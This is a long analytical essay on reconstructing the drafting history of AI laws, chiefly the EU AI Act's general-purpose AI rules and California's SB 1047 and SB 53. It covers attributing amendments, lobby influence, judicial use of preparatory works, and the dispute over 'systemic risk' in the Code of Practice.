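**Intermediate versions.** California's constitution requires the final text of a bill to be in print and online for 72 hours before the last vote. When SB 1047 was rewritten in August, the longest wait was the four days between Wiener's announcement and the new version. By contrast, versions 2 and 3 of the EU's compromise on general-purpose AI are still not public three years later. New York publishes each amended version of a bill, but not the drafts that the governor's office and the sponsors exchange afterwards.

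The difference affects how precisely one can date a concept. The surviving drafts place the phrase about control in Recital 110 within a five-week window. The window for "critical harm" as a free-standing definition is two days.

Californian bill analyses list the outside organisations that sponsored a bill, whereas the covers of Council compromise texts list only the Presidency. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This overlap makes it less surprising that SB 53 kept so much of SB 1047.

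The disclosure covers the whole bill, though, so it does not identify who suggested a particular clause. It can also draw attention away from opponents, who change bills too. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of trade groups opposed SB 53 "unless amended". By September, amendments had cut the maximum fine by 90% and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The timing suggests that the opposition had some effect, but an analysis that lists positions and amendments separately cannot show which objection led to which change.

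New York leaves the clearest record of bargaining with the governor or among leaders, because the parties have to put the result into a second bill. Comparing S6953B with Chapter 96 shows what changed after the Legislature passed the first bill, much as comparing the Parliament's mandate with the AI Act shows what changed in trilogue. The offers in between, including Hochul's proposed rewrite and her flat $1 million fine, are known only from journalists and law firms.

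In California, a governor's influence on a bill is harder to trace when he gets the changes he wants before it passes. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 is public, but if his staff asked for a change to SB 53 before it reached him, it would look like any other amendment by the author. The EU's four-column document gives more detail about where changes came from than either state's records do, but it is public for only a few negotiations.

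## Who introduced a concept: signatures, drafters and lobbyists

California's bill analyses list the outside organisations behind a bill, but EU drafting papers contain nothing comparable. People who want to know who introduced a concept into the AI Act therefore tend to take the name on the document where it first appears. That name answers only one of four questions. In the case of Adam Bielan's Amendment 2284, which would have kept general purpose AI systems outside the Act, all four have different answers:

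| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Amendment 2284, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| X signed the text | The name on the amendment or cover | Bielan, perhaps with others |
| X wrote the words | Older drafts, file versions, correspondence | Whoever drafted the Slovenian Presidency's Article 52a in 2021 |
| X had the idea | Documents older than the wording, interviews | Unknown, since 18 governments had sent the Presidency comments before it wrote the article |
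| X's support got it adopted | Votes, mandates, trilogue papers | Nobody, because the exclusion failed |

### The argument from first appearance

Most claims about who introduced a concept rest on a short argument:

- **Premise 1:** The concept first appears in X's text.
- **Premise 2:** X chose the wording.
- **Conclusion:** X introduced the concept.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only in a narrow sense. The Parliament put "foundation model" into a draft law, for example, but the idea came from researchers at Stanford, and the Parliament's support did not get the term adopted.

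Premise 1 depends on a thorough search and on each document coming from a single person or institution, but many drafts of the AI Act had several contributors.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because a signature is poor evidence of who wrote something. Members of the Parliament sign dozens of amendments, and their staff or colleagues often prepare the text. Marco Maas helped set up LobbyPlag, a website that compared amendments with lobbyists' papers. He described asking a German member where the wording of an amendment had come from, "and he said he had no idea" (Hastings (2013), in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*).

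### Amendments with several signatures

Parltrack's *171 Amendments of Christel SCHALDEMOSE related to 2021/0106(COD)* begins with Amendment 316, which adds the environment and the EU's values to the aims in Recital 1. Parltrack also lists it under other members who signed it. The totals for Tudorache (361), Schaldemose (171) and Bielan (93) add up to 625 listings, but the number of separate amendments may be lower. Ranking members by these totals would favour frequent co-signers.

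To avoid this, a researcher can count each combination of committee and amendment number once. The number alone is not enough because committees number their amendments separately. For example, Eva Maydell's draft for the industry committee and the Legal Affairs opinion each have an Amendment 38, on different subjects. The Parliament's own amendment documents print all the signatories above each text.

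The commercial data firm EUmatrix counts the member who initiated an amendment separately from the co-signatories. Its *Analysis of EP committee amendments on budget & administration* includes 169 amendments on the budget of the EU's agencies. The totals for the seven political groups add up to 169, so EUmatrix counted no amendment twice. However, an "initiator" is also a signatory and may have received the text from someone else.

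Near-duplicate amendments need the same care. Amendment 442 on Schaldemose's page proposes a Recital 17a against police systems that predict offending. It ends with the same sentence as the Recital 17a that Parltrack lists under Tudorache. The two members may have signed one amendment together, or one may have adapted the other's text. Comparing the amendment numbers and the full wording would show which.

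### Governments behind a Presidency text

A Presidency text can contain another government's request without attributing it.

Agence Europe treated the codes of practice in the final deal as the ones that "Paris, Berlin and Rome" had called for, but the Council notes from autumn 2023 list only the Spanish Presidency as the sender. Someone who read only the notes could easily credit Spain with an instrument that three other governments were demanding.

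Governments' written comments are better evidence of who asked for what. For example, the replies to the Slovenian Presidency could show whether another government used the term "general purpose AI system" first.

### The Commission as a drafter

Although the Commission is formally only a facilitator in trilogues, it seems to have written much of the chapter on general-purpose AI models.

The Commission probably supplied the base text for version 4 of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December 2023. The main evidence is that version 4 marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal", and editors normally mark changes against the text they are working from. This fits DLA Piper's report that the Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. Cornelia Kutterer also writes, in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*,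 that the Commission and proposals from the Spanish Presidency guided the agreement. All three sources may refer to versions of one document, so they are not three independent confirmations.

The Commission also had influence without a vote. Under the EU treaties, the Council can generally amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes only if all member states agree. This gave negotiators a reason to involve the Commission, in addition to its technical staff.

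Version 4 has no named author and contains contributions from more than one institution. A recital on the summary of training content is labelled "proposed by EP" and is in quotation marks, as if someone had pasted it from an email or another file. Under this recital, the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Most of the recital survives in Recital 107 of the Act. Another recital, on the number of parameters, is labelled only as a "proposal", with no indication of whose. A footnote contains a request for a further recital on model cards, which are short documents describing a model.

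The Parliament's label, "proposed by EP", suggests that most of the surrounding text came from elsewhere, since otherwise the label would have had little purpose. But it doesn't identify a member, an adviser or an outside source.

The same caution applies to the Commission. If it wrote the base text, it may have chosen the phrase "general-purpose AI model", or it may have put into legal language what the Parliament and the Presidency had already agreed in a meeting. The missing versions would show when each passage appeared, but a researcher would need the accompanying emails to find out who asked for it.

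### Whose approach won

Introducing a concept is different from getting it adopted, and accounts of the AI Act differ on whose support got its concepts adopted. Just after the deal, Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" on foundation models, while the Council seemed to have the advantage on security. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's rapporteurs, credited "the resilience of the European Parliament". Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary for AI, called the deal "a historical achievement" and did not name a winner.

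A month later, Kutterer gave a more mixed account, tracing the substance of the rules to the Parliament, their structure to the Council, and other elements to the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The Parliament clearly won compared with the position of France, Germany and Italy, which wanted codes in place of binding rules, but it gave up a good deal compared with its own Article 28b. The Council's general approach had no separate duties for models, so the Council moved further than the Parliament on whether to regulate them.

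The accounts also differ in reliability. Benifei had an obvious interest in crediting the Parliament, so his statement is weaker evidence than one against his interests would have been. Agence Europe is a more neutral source, but technical meetings were still to come when it reported the result. Kutterer worked from a leaked compromise text and warned that the official one was not yet available.

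Bargaining across subjects makes the question harder still. The negotiators settled the rules on foundation models in the first 22 hours of talks, which ended at 1 pm on Thursday 7 December. On Friday they turned to banned practices and national security, and the Council obtained exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Some governments may have accepted foundation-model rules they disliked in return for exceptions for their police. Comparing only the drafts on general-purpose AI would miss such an exchange.

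### Matching amendments to lobby papers

Wording can also come from outside the institutions. The basic way to check is to collect lobbyists' position papers, compare them with the amendments, and have someone read the matches.

The comparison should include only the words that an amendment adds or removes. Schaldemose's Amendment 409, for example, adds 11 words to a recital that already had more than 60 from the Commission. If a lobby group's paper quotes the same recital in full, a program that compares whole passages will find a long match made up entirely of the Commission's words.

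The website LobbyPlag made this method well known in February 2013, during negotiations on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had noticed that some amendments repeated text from papers by companies and banks. He took this evidence to the journalist Richard Gutjahr and the data journalism group OpenDataCity, who built the site using Parltrack's data. According to Open Knowledge Foundation's *Lobbyplag who is really writing the law* (2013), the team then raised €8,000 for tools that would let volunteers compare the texts with help from algorithms.

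The Daily Dot, a news website, reported 64 passages identical to lobbyists' memos. Nineteen members had tabled copied amendments, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013), written by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The best-known figures concern three British Conservatives:

| Member | Share of amendments with lobby content | Amendments copied from industry |
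|---|---|---|
| Malcolm Harbour | 25.45% | 14 |
| Sajjad Karim | 23.64% | – |
| Giles Chichester | 22.73% | 10 |

The percentages come from Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* and the counts from Corporate Europe Observatory. Together they imply that Harbour tabled about 55 amendments and Chichester about 44. With totals this small, one doubtful match would change either share by about two percentage points.

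The 64 passages would be about 2% of the amendments that *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments* (Horten, 2013) reports for the lead committee, but the two figures probably do not cover the same set. The rapporteur published those amendments in March, a month after LobbyPlag's first count.

Some of the copied text got past the tabling stage. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that the internal market committee had adopted an opinion containing wording from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce.

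Harbour denied that he had simply passed on other people's demands. He told Hastings that he had consulted widely, including with consumer representatives, and had tabled the amendments he thought would most improve the law. If so, he selected the wording but did not write it. "Chose the wording" in Premise 2 can mean either selecting text or writing it, and the member who had no idea where his text came from may have done neither.

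Open Knowledge Foundation's account gives no error rate for LobbyPlag. Techdirt's *How Lobbyists' Changes To EU Data Protection Regulation Were Copied Word-For-Word* includes deletions among the similarities, but two people who independently dislike a paragraph may propose identical amendments to delete it. A new definition with the same unusual phrasing is much stronger evidence of copying.

The choice of papers collected also affects whose wording appears to have been copied. Hastings reports that members who worried about companies weakening the law had leaked the lobbying demands they received. A collection built this way will contain more papers from industry than from privacy groups, so more copying from industry will be found. Privacy groups' wording was also found, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of such projects. In response to this comparison, the Green member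 Eva Lichtenberger said that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and campaign groups far fewer.

Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, objected to treating the matches as a list of offenders. She argued that someone has to work out what each amendment would do and why a group wanted it, and that this can't be automated. A copied amendment can also improve a law.

In *The Politics of Datafication*, Hildén (2019) used plagiarism software and lobby papers that LobbyPlag had collected to follow the GDPR through to the final text. He found that the Commission's proposal was closer to civil society's positions, while members of the Parliament were highly open to business influence until June 2013. That month, Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and privacy became a much more prominent issue.

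The Parliament's first-reading text rested largely on amendments by its rapporteur, Jan Philipp Albrecht, and his allies, according to a University of Helsinki doctoral dissertation. Much of the copying that LobbyPlag had exposed therefore did not decide the Parliament's position. The final law was closer to the Council's text, and the public does not know which lobbyists the ministers had consulted. A later article, *Lobby In/Policy Out?* (Hildén, 2021), concluded that interest groups had been the first to introduce key concepts in the GDPR. They can have introduced these ideas even where other people wrote the law's articles.

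Newer methods use language models to look for shared positions instead of shared wording. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* started with 104,996 amendments from 2014 to 2019. The researchers gave a language model the old and new versions of each provision and had it write a sentence that a lobby group in favour of the change might have put in a position paper. They then compared these sentences with summaries of real position papers.

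The researchers had no list of proven links to test their results against, so they used retweets and declared meetings between members and lobby groups. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They define a link as similar views on an issue and state that a link does not show influence.

Two of the study's choices limit the method's use for tracing new concepts. The model tended to produce made-up explanations when an amendment added or deleted a whole article, so the study kept only the 88,853 amendments that modified existing provisions. That filter would have excluded Maydell's Article 28a on general purpose AI. The study also excluded papers by individual companies, on the grounds that companies rarely publish their own, so it would have missed a paper like OpenAI's.

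### Lobbying on the AI Act

**OpenAI.** The best-documented case comes from Commission records that the magazine TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, describes three contacts:

- In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. The Commission's record notes their concern that general purpose AI systems would count as high-risk.
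- In September 2022, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.
- On 31 March 2023, it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials.

The white paper opposed an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". The Parliament's mandate of June 2023 did not include the amendment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), who reviewed the paper for TIME, said, "They got what they asked for."

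That describes the outcome fairly but does not establish its cause. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses. The Slovenian text of November 2021 already took this approach, seven months before OpenAI's first meeting with the Commission. Judging by the dates in these records, OpenAI supported an existing idea. Because the amendment disappeared, there is no new wording to compare with the white paper.

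The case is stronger for AI that only assists people. OpenAI argued that drafting job descriptions or exam questions should not count as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that a later exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI's request came before the exemption and resembles it in substance, but showing that officials acted on OpenAI's white paper would still require a draft or an email that refers to it.

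OpenAI said it wrote the paper "at the request of policymakers". The company also told TIME that it supported making foundation models a separate category, but it did not claim to have proposed the concept.

The June 2023 text that Perrigo describes as final was only the Parliament's negotiating mandate, so anything OpenAI obtained in it could still be changed or removed in the trilogues.

**The Future of Life Institute**, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the opposite result. In a paper published in May 2022, it argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI systems. The French Presidency's text, which covered them, is dated 13 May. These dates are too close for the order of publication to show much about who influenced whom. The French drafters must have started work earlier, and they could have heard the institute's arguments before it published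 them. Dated correspondence between the institute and the Presidency would be much better evidence.

Kutterer calls the regulation of foundation model providers one of the most heavily lobbied topics of the trilogues. In an October 2023 paper, Google asked for the removal of the "at scale" category, and the next drafts dropped it. But the three large member states were pressing for lighter rules in the same weeks, and the drafters already knew that counting users would be difficult. When several powerful actors want the same outcome, timing alone is not enough to credit one of them.

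In October 2023, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) asked negotiators to define "frontier models" by the computation used to train them. Bas wrote it for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), a science-policy organisation, and suggested a starting threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which only seven models then exceeded. The paper also asked for independent evaluations, an AI Office and no exemption for open-source frontier models.

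The Act resembles the paper in several ways, including the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Bas drew on sources that the negotiators also had, so the similarities may not be the result of lobbying. Bas points out that the Parliament's mandate already called for AI Office guidelines on when training counts as a "large training run". For the definition of a frontier model, Bas refers readers to the July 2023 paper that Kutterer identifies as a likely source for the Act.

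Kutterer attributes the original suggestion to regulate by computation to the "Center for AI Governance", but her footnote cites a study of trends in training computation, not a submission to the negotiators. The study could explain where the measurement came from, but not who proposed it to them.

One passage in the RCG paper shows a lobbyist copying from the Parliament. It calls for models with appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity", the same six qualities listed four months earlier in the Parliament's Article 28b. Bas was adapting that article to frontier models. A program that ignored dates could report that a member had copied a lobbyist.

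### Telling copying from other explanations

Most shared passages have at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator copied a lobby paper | An older paper with distinctive wording, and proof of delivery | The amendments that repeated Amazon's and eBay's papers |
| The legislator asked for the text | An invitation dated before the paper | OpenAI's account of its white paper |
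| Both used another document | The older document itself | The July 2023 paper on frontier models |
| The lobbyist copied the legislator | A draft older than the paper | The six qualities in the RCG paper |
| Coincidence | Short or standard wording, or a plain deletion | "By written agreement" in Bielan's amendment and the Act |

Lobby groups also copy from each other. Pagliari and Young (2020), in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, compared responses to the same European Commission consultations. Two Austrian business associations had sent letters in 2017 with several nearly identical paragraphs. One wrote "The Austrian insurance industry welcomes" where the other had "The industry welcomes". The researchers had to exclude one matching passage as a false match because both letters were quoting an EU regulator.

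Pagliari and Young treat the remaining matches as evidence that groups did not write their responses independently, but not as evidence of who wrote the text. The groups may have drafted it together, one may have supplied it to the other, or both may have taken it from a trade association. Their method also misses text that a group has translated.

When a legislator's text matches several papers, it is harder to tell who wrote it. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* describes identical amendments that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope sent the Commission, asking it to keep information on individual data centres confidential. The Commission copied them into a delegated act, a type of law that it adopts itself. The article calls Microsoft the Commission's "ghostwriter". That is plausible because Microsoft has been a member of DigitalEurope, but the identical text doesn't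 show which of them wrote it. The evidence that the Commission copied it is much stronger.

Emails and requests for documents are usually the best way to decide between these explanations, because they can show who sent a text, when, and whether an official had asked for it. Draft amendments attached to an email are especially useful. But an official may never have read a paper they received, so proof of delivery has to come with some sign that they used it.

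Meeting registers show contact and sometimes the subject, but rarely what anyone proposed. They are also incomplete for the period when members were amending the AI Act. In 2022, members who neither led work on a law nor chaired a committee could choose whether to publish their meetings, according to Transparency International EU's *Explanatory note lobby brief* (2024). They could also add old meetings later. A member who tabled an amendment in June 2022 may therefore have met lobbyists even if the register lists no meeting.

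Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* explains that reforms after the Qatargate corruption scandal now require all members and their assistants to publish their meetings. The stricter rules improve the evidence for recent laws but make comparisons over time risky. An analysis quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* counts 38 meetings between Meta and members of three right-wing and far-right groups in the current parliamentary term, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the term before. Some of that increase could come from the new duty to publish.

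Interviews can reveal conversations that left no documents. Pagliari and Young list the usual problems, including fading memories, staff turnover and low response rates. An interview soon after the vote with the assistant who prepared the amendment is likely to be more useful than one with the member years later. Members can also volunteer the information. After LobbyPlag launched, two pledged to disclose their sources, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation.

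## What drafts can prove about meaning and intention

Even if a researcher found an email showing who wrote a phrase in the AI Act and why, it would not settle what the phrase means in law. Justifications, emails and interviews can help establish what an individual drafter meant. What the institutions agreed depends on the text they adopted and on what they told each other during the talks. The courts, and ultimately the Court of Justice of the European Union, decide what the adopted words mean in law.

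A draft's meaning can differ from its drafter's intention. In 2022, for example, Eva Maydell proposed an article on general purpose AI in which the word "shall" would have created a duty, but she disclaimed that duty in her justification.

### How the Court of Justice uses preparatory documents

The Court considers a provision's wording, context and purpose. In *To Say What the Law of the EU Is*, Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons (2013) treat the drafting record, or *travaux préparatoires* (preparatory works), as part of the context. Lenaerts was a judge at the Court when he co-wrote the paper and later became the Court's president. The paper concludes that the record plays a limited role compared with the other methods, but one that is "far from being marginal".

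That role has grown, which Frick and Schønberg (2003) attribute to more detailed legislation, better preparatory documents and changes in how the EU is governed. Hans Kutscher, a former president of the Court, believed that judges cannot base an interpretation on documents the public cannot see. On that view, courts could not use the unpublished versions of the compromise on general-purpose AI to interpret the law, even if historians could learn a lot from them.

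In *Antonissen* (1991), the Court refused to rely on a statement in the Council's minutes about how long people could stay in another member state while looking for work. It held that a declaration made during preparatory work has "no legal significance" unless the provision's wording refers to its content.

The drafting record did count in *Badische Erfrischungs-Getränke* (1997), a case about whether water must benefit health to qualify as natural mineral water. The Commission had proposed a definition that mentioned "properties favourable to health", but the Council adopted one that did not. The Court concluded that the Council had not intended to make health benefits a condition. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons derive from the judgment the general rule that nobody should interpret a law in a way that undoes the legislators' departure from a proposal. They also apply the rule to Parliament's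 amendments that the Council was unwilling to accept.

*Leffler* (2005) shows the limits of arguments from drafting history. The Court would not let an alleged drafting history, described by a commentator, override an interpretation that gave a regulation practical effect and made it apply uniformly across the EU.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the Court, gave the clearest ranking in 2013. She wrote that drafting history is a supplementary aid, for when the meaning is "still unclear" after a reader has considered the wording, context and objectives. She was writing about the EU treaties, but her ranking fits the judgments on ordinary legislation reasonably well.

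Language also limits the value of drafts. The negotiators' surviving texts on general-purpose AI models are in English, while the adopted Act exists in 24 languages, all with equal authority. When the language versions of a law diverge, the Court turns to the law's general scheme and purpose. An argument that depends on the exact sense of two English words in a Council note is therefore weaker in court than it appears.

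### Whether a legislature can have an intention

Hundreds of members of the Parliament voted for the AI Act, and the Council approved it on behalf of 27 governments. It is unlikely that all these people understood "systemic risk" the same way, or that most of them had studied the definition. So it is doubtful that "the intention of the legislature" refers to anything. Advocate General Jean-Pierre Warner raised this objection in 1976 about the Council, which was then much smaller. He pointed out that its members could all accept the same wording and still understand it differently.

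The objection is especially strong for the term "systemic risk." Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the term entered the Act late and works less as a precise category than as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do. If so, some negotiators may have accepted it because each could read it in their own way.

In the mineral water judgment, the Court wrote about what the Council "did not intend", but its argument works without any claim about what ministers were thinking. The Council received a proposal containing the health condition and adopted a text without it. A court that read the condition back in would be applying the proposal instead of the law, even if every minister had a different reason for leaving it out.

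A rejected alternative can rule out one meaning, but it does not establish which of the remaining meanings is correct. A deletion is also not always a rejection, because drafters sometimes remove words they consider superfluous. For example, when they dropped "products, capital and services" from the definition of systemic risk, they did not necessarily exclude economic harm. The later definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, which may have made the older words unnecessary.

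The status of the alternative also matters. The mineral water proposal was an official document that the Council had formally considered, whereas the December text is an unofficial working version that the full Parliament never voted on.

### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

The dispute over systemic risk began with the drafts of the Code of Practice. The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024. Its compulsory risks included large-scale illegal discrimination, as well as persuasion and manipulation, which covered election interference.

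The third draft, of March 2025, kept harmful manipulation on the compulsory list but moved discrimination, privacy and other risks to fundamental rights to an optional one. A provider would assess an optional risk in full only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the model. For example, if a very advanced model gave job applicants lower ratings for writing in a dialect, and smaller models did the same, the provider could decide that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities and not assess it in full.

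Later that month, eight of the people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They were Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs; six shadow rapporteurs from four political groups; and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish Presidency. They wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

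They argued that the Act has two separate steps. The first is to decide whether a model belongs in the top category, based on its capabilities or its impact. If it does, its provider must then assess any systemic risk it may pose, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They thought the draft Code had confused the criteria for the first step with the risks that providers assess in the second.

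The negotiators compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform designated as very large must assess a list of risks without first proving that each is severe enough. They also cited the AI Act's purpose, which includes protecting fundamental rights and democracy, and case law under which only the legislature can set the essential rules on a subject. They argued that a code of practice therefore cannot narrow what the legislators agreed, and they asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did.

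The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, added an argument from context in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Providers in the top category must report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of fundamental-rights law. It would be odd if a provider had to report such harm afterwards but did not have to look for it beforehand.

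The stated reason for the change in the third draft was that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, deal better with these risks. CDT replied that the DSA's risk assessments apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so a company that just supplies a model has no such duty. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would apply to the company that builds the hiring tool, but they require it to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own system's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the company may not be able to reduce it much.

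### The case for a narrower reading

The opposing case rests on the opening words of Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The negotiators quoted the list of harms at the end of that definition but not these words.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter set out this reading in July 2025, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that the risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

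The structure of the Act supports the Code's drafters. Article 51 sorts models by their capabilities and does not depend on the definition of systemic risk. That definition matters mostly in Article 55, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The limit to high-impact capabilities is therefore part of what the Act means by a systemic risk, and the drafters did not have to borrow it from the rules on designation. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons explain that the Court also assumes legislators avoid redundant provisions. If every harm that a designated model might do to fundamental rights counted as a systemic risk, the definition's opening words, which set this limit, would add nothing.

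However, the same assumption is a problem for a strict version of this reading. The legislators put fundamental rights in the definition, and Recital 110 includes bias and discrimination among its examples. Kutterer had noted that smaller models have such faults too, so under a strict reading these parts of the text would apply to almost nothing.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks to remove harmful manipulation from the compulsory list as well, partly because it "is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities". A strict reading of "specific" would also cover fewer risks over time, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best current models. Once cheaper models could help with cyberattacks, that risk might stop counting as systemic even as it became more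 common.

### What the drafts support

The Council's plan of October 2023 supports the negotiators' position, because under it providers would look for systemic risks, such as mass disinformation, once their model was in the top category. But the plan did not define systemic risk, so it cannot show how the drafters meant to limit the term when they later wrote a definition.

A change in the last days of the talks helps them more. The definition of 6 December mentioned fundamental rights, which the definition of 28 November had not. Legislators could have adopted the earlier text but chose the later one, so they cannot have produced a law in which risks to fundamental rights never count. The drafters also took the phrase about actual or foreseeable negative effects from the DSA, which supports the letter's comparison.

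But the DSA has no equivalent of "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The phrase appears in the definitions of 28 November and 6 December and in the adopted Act. Between these versions the drafters changed the list of harms, the role of reach and the threshold for computation but kept this phrase, so it is unlikely to be a leftover that nobody noticed.

The drafts are also evidence against one detail of the negotiators' account. The negotiators quoted Recital 111 to show that a model can enter the category because of its reach, but the drafters had removed reach as a separate route from the article by 6 December.

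The deleted route is also the best clue to what "specific to" meant in November. It would have allowed regulators to put a popular model in the top category even if it lacked high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading of the definition, the provider of such a model would have had no systemic risks to assess. The drafters presumably expected the provider to have some, which suggests a looser reading, but they may not have noticed the contradiction. Deleting the route removed the problem by tying the category more closely to capabilities.

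None of the public drafts explains the phrase "specific to" or records a discussion of it. The most useful evidence would be a rejected proposal to delete the phrase, or a note explaining why the drafters added it. Either could be in the Commission's text of 19 November or in the missing versions 2 and 3.

The surviving drafts therefore rule out the extreme positions that risks to fundamental rights can never be systemic and that the opening words have no effect. They leave room for a middle reading, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) applies to environmental damage. The paper counts this damage as systemic, even though smaller models also cause it, because it is "disproportionately greater in the most advanced models". On this reading, the bias in the hiring example would count as systemic if greater capabilities made it considerably worse. That is possible,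 since CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. The drafts do not establish whether this reading or a stricter one is correct.

### Recollection as evidence

Because the negotiators were present, they could know things that no surviving document records, for example that everyone at the table assumed discrimination was covered. They came from four political groups, and one of them had represented the Council, so it is less likely that they were just repeating one party's line.

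But they wrote 15 months after the deal, in the middle of a dispute about its meaning, and asked for a particular result. In such circumstances, even honest people tend to remember events as more orderly than they were. A draft from 28 November 2023 cannot have been adapted to an argument that began in 2025. The letter also gives only a conclusion about what the negotiators intended, without mentioning a meeting, proposal or exchange that someone could check against other people's notes.

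The eight signatories also could not speak for everyone who had agreed to the text. They do not include Dragoş Tudorache, the Parliament's other rapporteur, or anyone from the Commission, which seems to have written much of this chapter. Artigas had chaired for the Council, but the governments approved the text, and some of them had wanted much lighter rules.

A court would probably give the letter little weight as evidence of intention. If a statement in the Council's minutes has no legal significance unless the law's wording reflects it, a statement made two years later can hardly have more. The letter's arguments about wording, context and purpose could still carry weight, because they would be just as good coming from someone who had never attended a trilogue.

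The chairs' statement is not evidence of what the legislators intended either. The Commission appointed the chairs after the Act had become law, so they were interpreting a finished text. They also had a practical reason to prefer a narrow reading, since they expected hundreds of models to exceed the computation threshold within a few years.

### How the final Code settled the matter

The final Code, published in July 2025, gave each side part of what it wanted. Samwald and colleagues list risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole among five types of risk that every signatory must consider. When compiling its list of possible systemic risks, a signatory must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. Considering these risks is therefore no longer optional at the start of the process. The negotiators' letter may have contributed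 to this change, but civil society groups had asked for much the same thing.

The signatory then analyses each risk on its list. This step applies the narrower reading again, because it treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. The provider in the hiring example now has to list discrimination and examine it, but if it concludes that the bias is not specific to those capabilities, it can stop without writing scenarios or testing the model for this risk. On the negotiators' reading of the Act, it would have to assess the risk fully and reduce it.

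Harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks not subject to this analysis, despite the request in the lobby register to remove it. Its description mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so part of what the negotiators wanted is compulsory after all, at least when the harm comes from manipulating large numbers of people or important decision-makers.

The Code does not define "specific to". It lists "capability-dependent" (the risk grows with a model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier) as only a contributing characteristic. This suggests that its drafters thought "specific to" required something more, although they may have meant the contributing characteristics as clues to the essential ones. In cases of doubt, the Code refers readers back to the definition in Article 3(65), where the disagreement started.

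A code of practice cannot bind the Court of Justice, and the chairs did not treat the question as settled. In their statement accompanying the final text, they asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

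## What the record leaves out

Several arguments about the AI Act depend on documents that are not public, above all the Commission's text of 19 November 2023 and versions 2 and 3 of the compromise on general-purpose AI. Some of what happened that autumn may not be in any document. The Presidency told the ambassadors in a Council of the EU note of 24 November that there had been six technical meetings with the Parliament in the month since the fourth trilogue, "as well as numerous informal contacts".

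Negotiators could have settled a lot in those contacts. In mid-October, the plan for the most capable models had neither a definition of systemic risk nor a number for the computation threshold. By 28 November, the draft had both, along with a new name for the models. Staff could have agreed on any of this in a meeting, on the phone or over lunch, and the surviving drafts would look the same. The Presidency wrote that the technical meetings had covered "all outstanding articles", and it listed only twelve topics for the politicians to negotiate at the fifth trilogue, so staff had in effect already decided most of the other provisions.

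The governments' views from that month should be easier to recover. Between 9 and 23 November, the Presidency consulted them in the working party and through written questionnaires, so their answers probably still exist.

### Why documents are missing

| Cause | Example | What might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | The informal contacts of autumn 2023 | Interviews, or emails that mention a conversation |
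| An institution has not released it | Versions 2 and 3 of the compromise on general-purpose AI | A request for access that gives the title and date |
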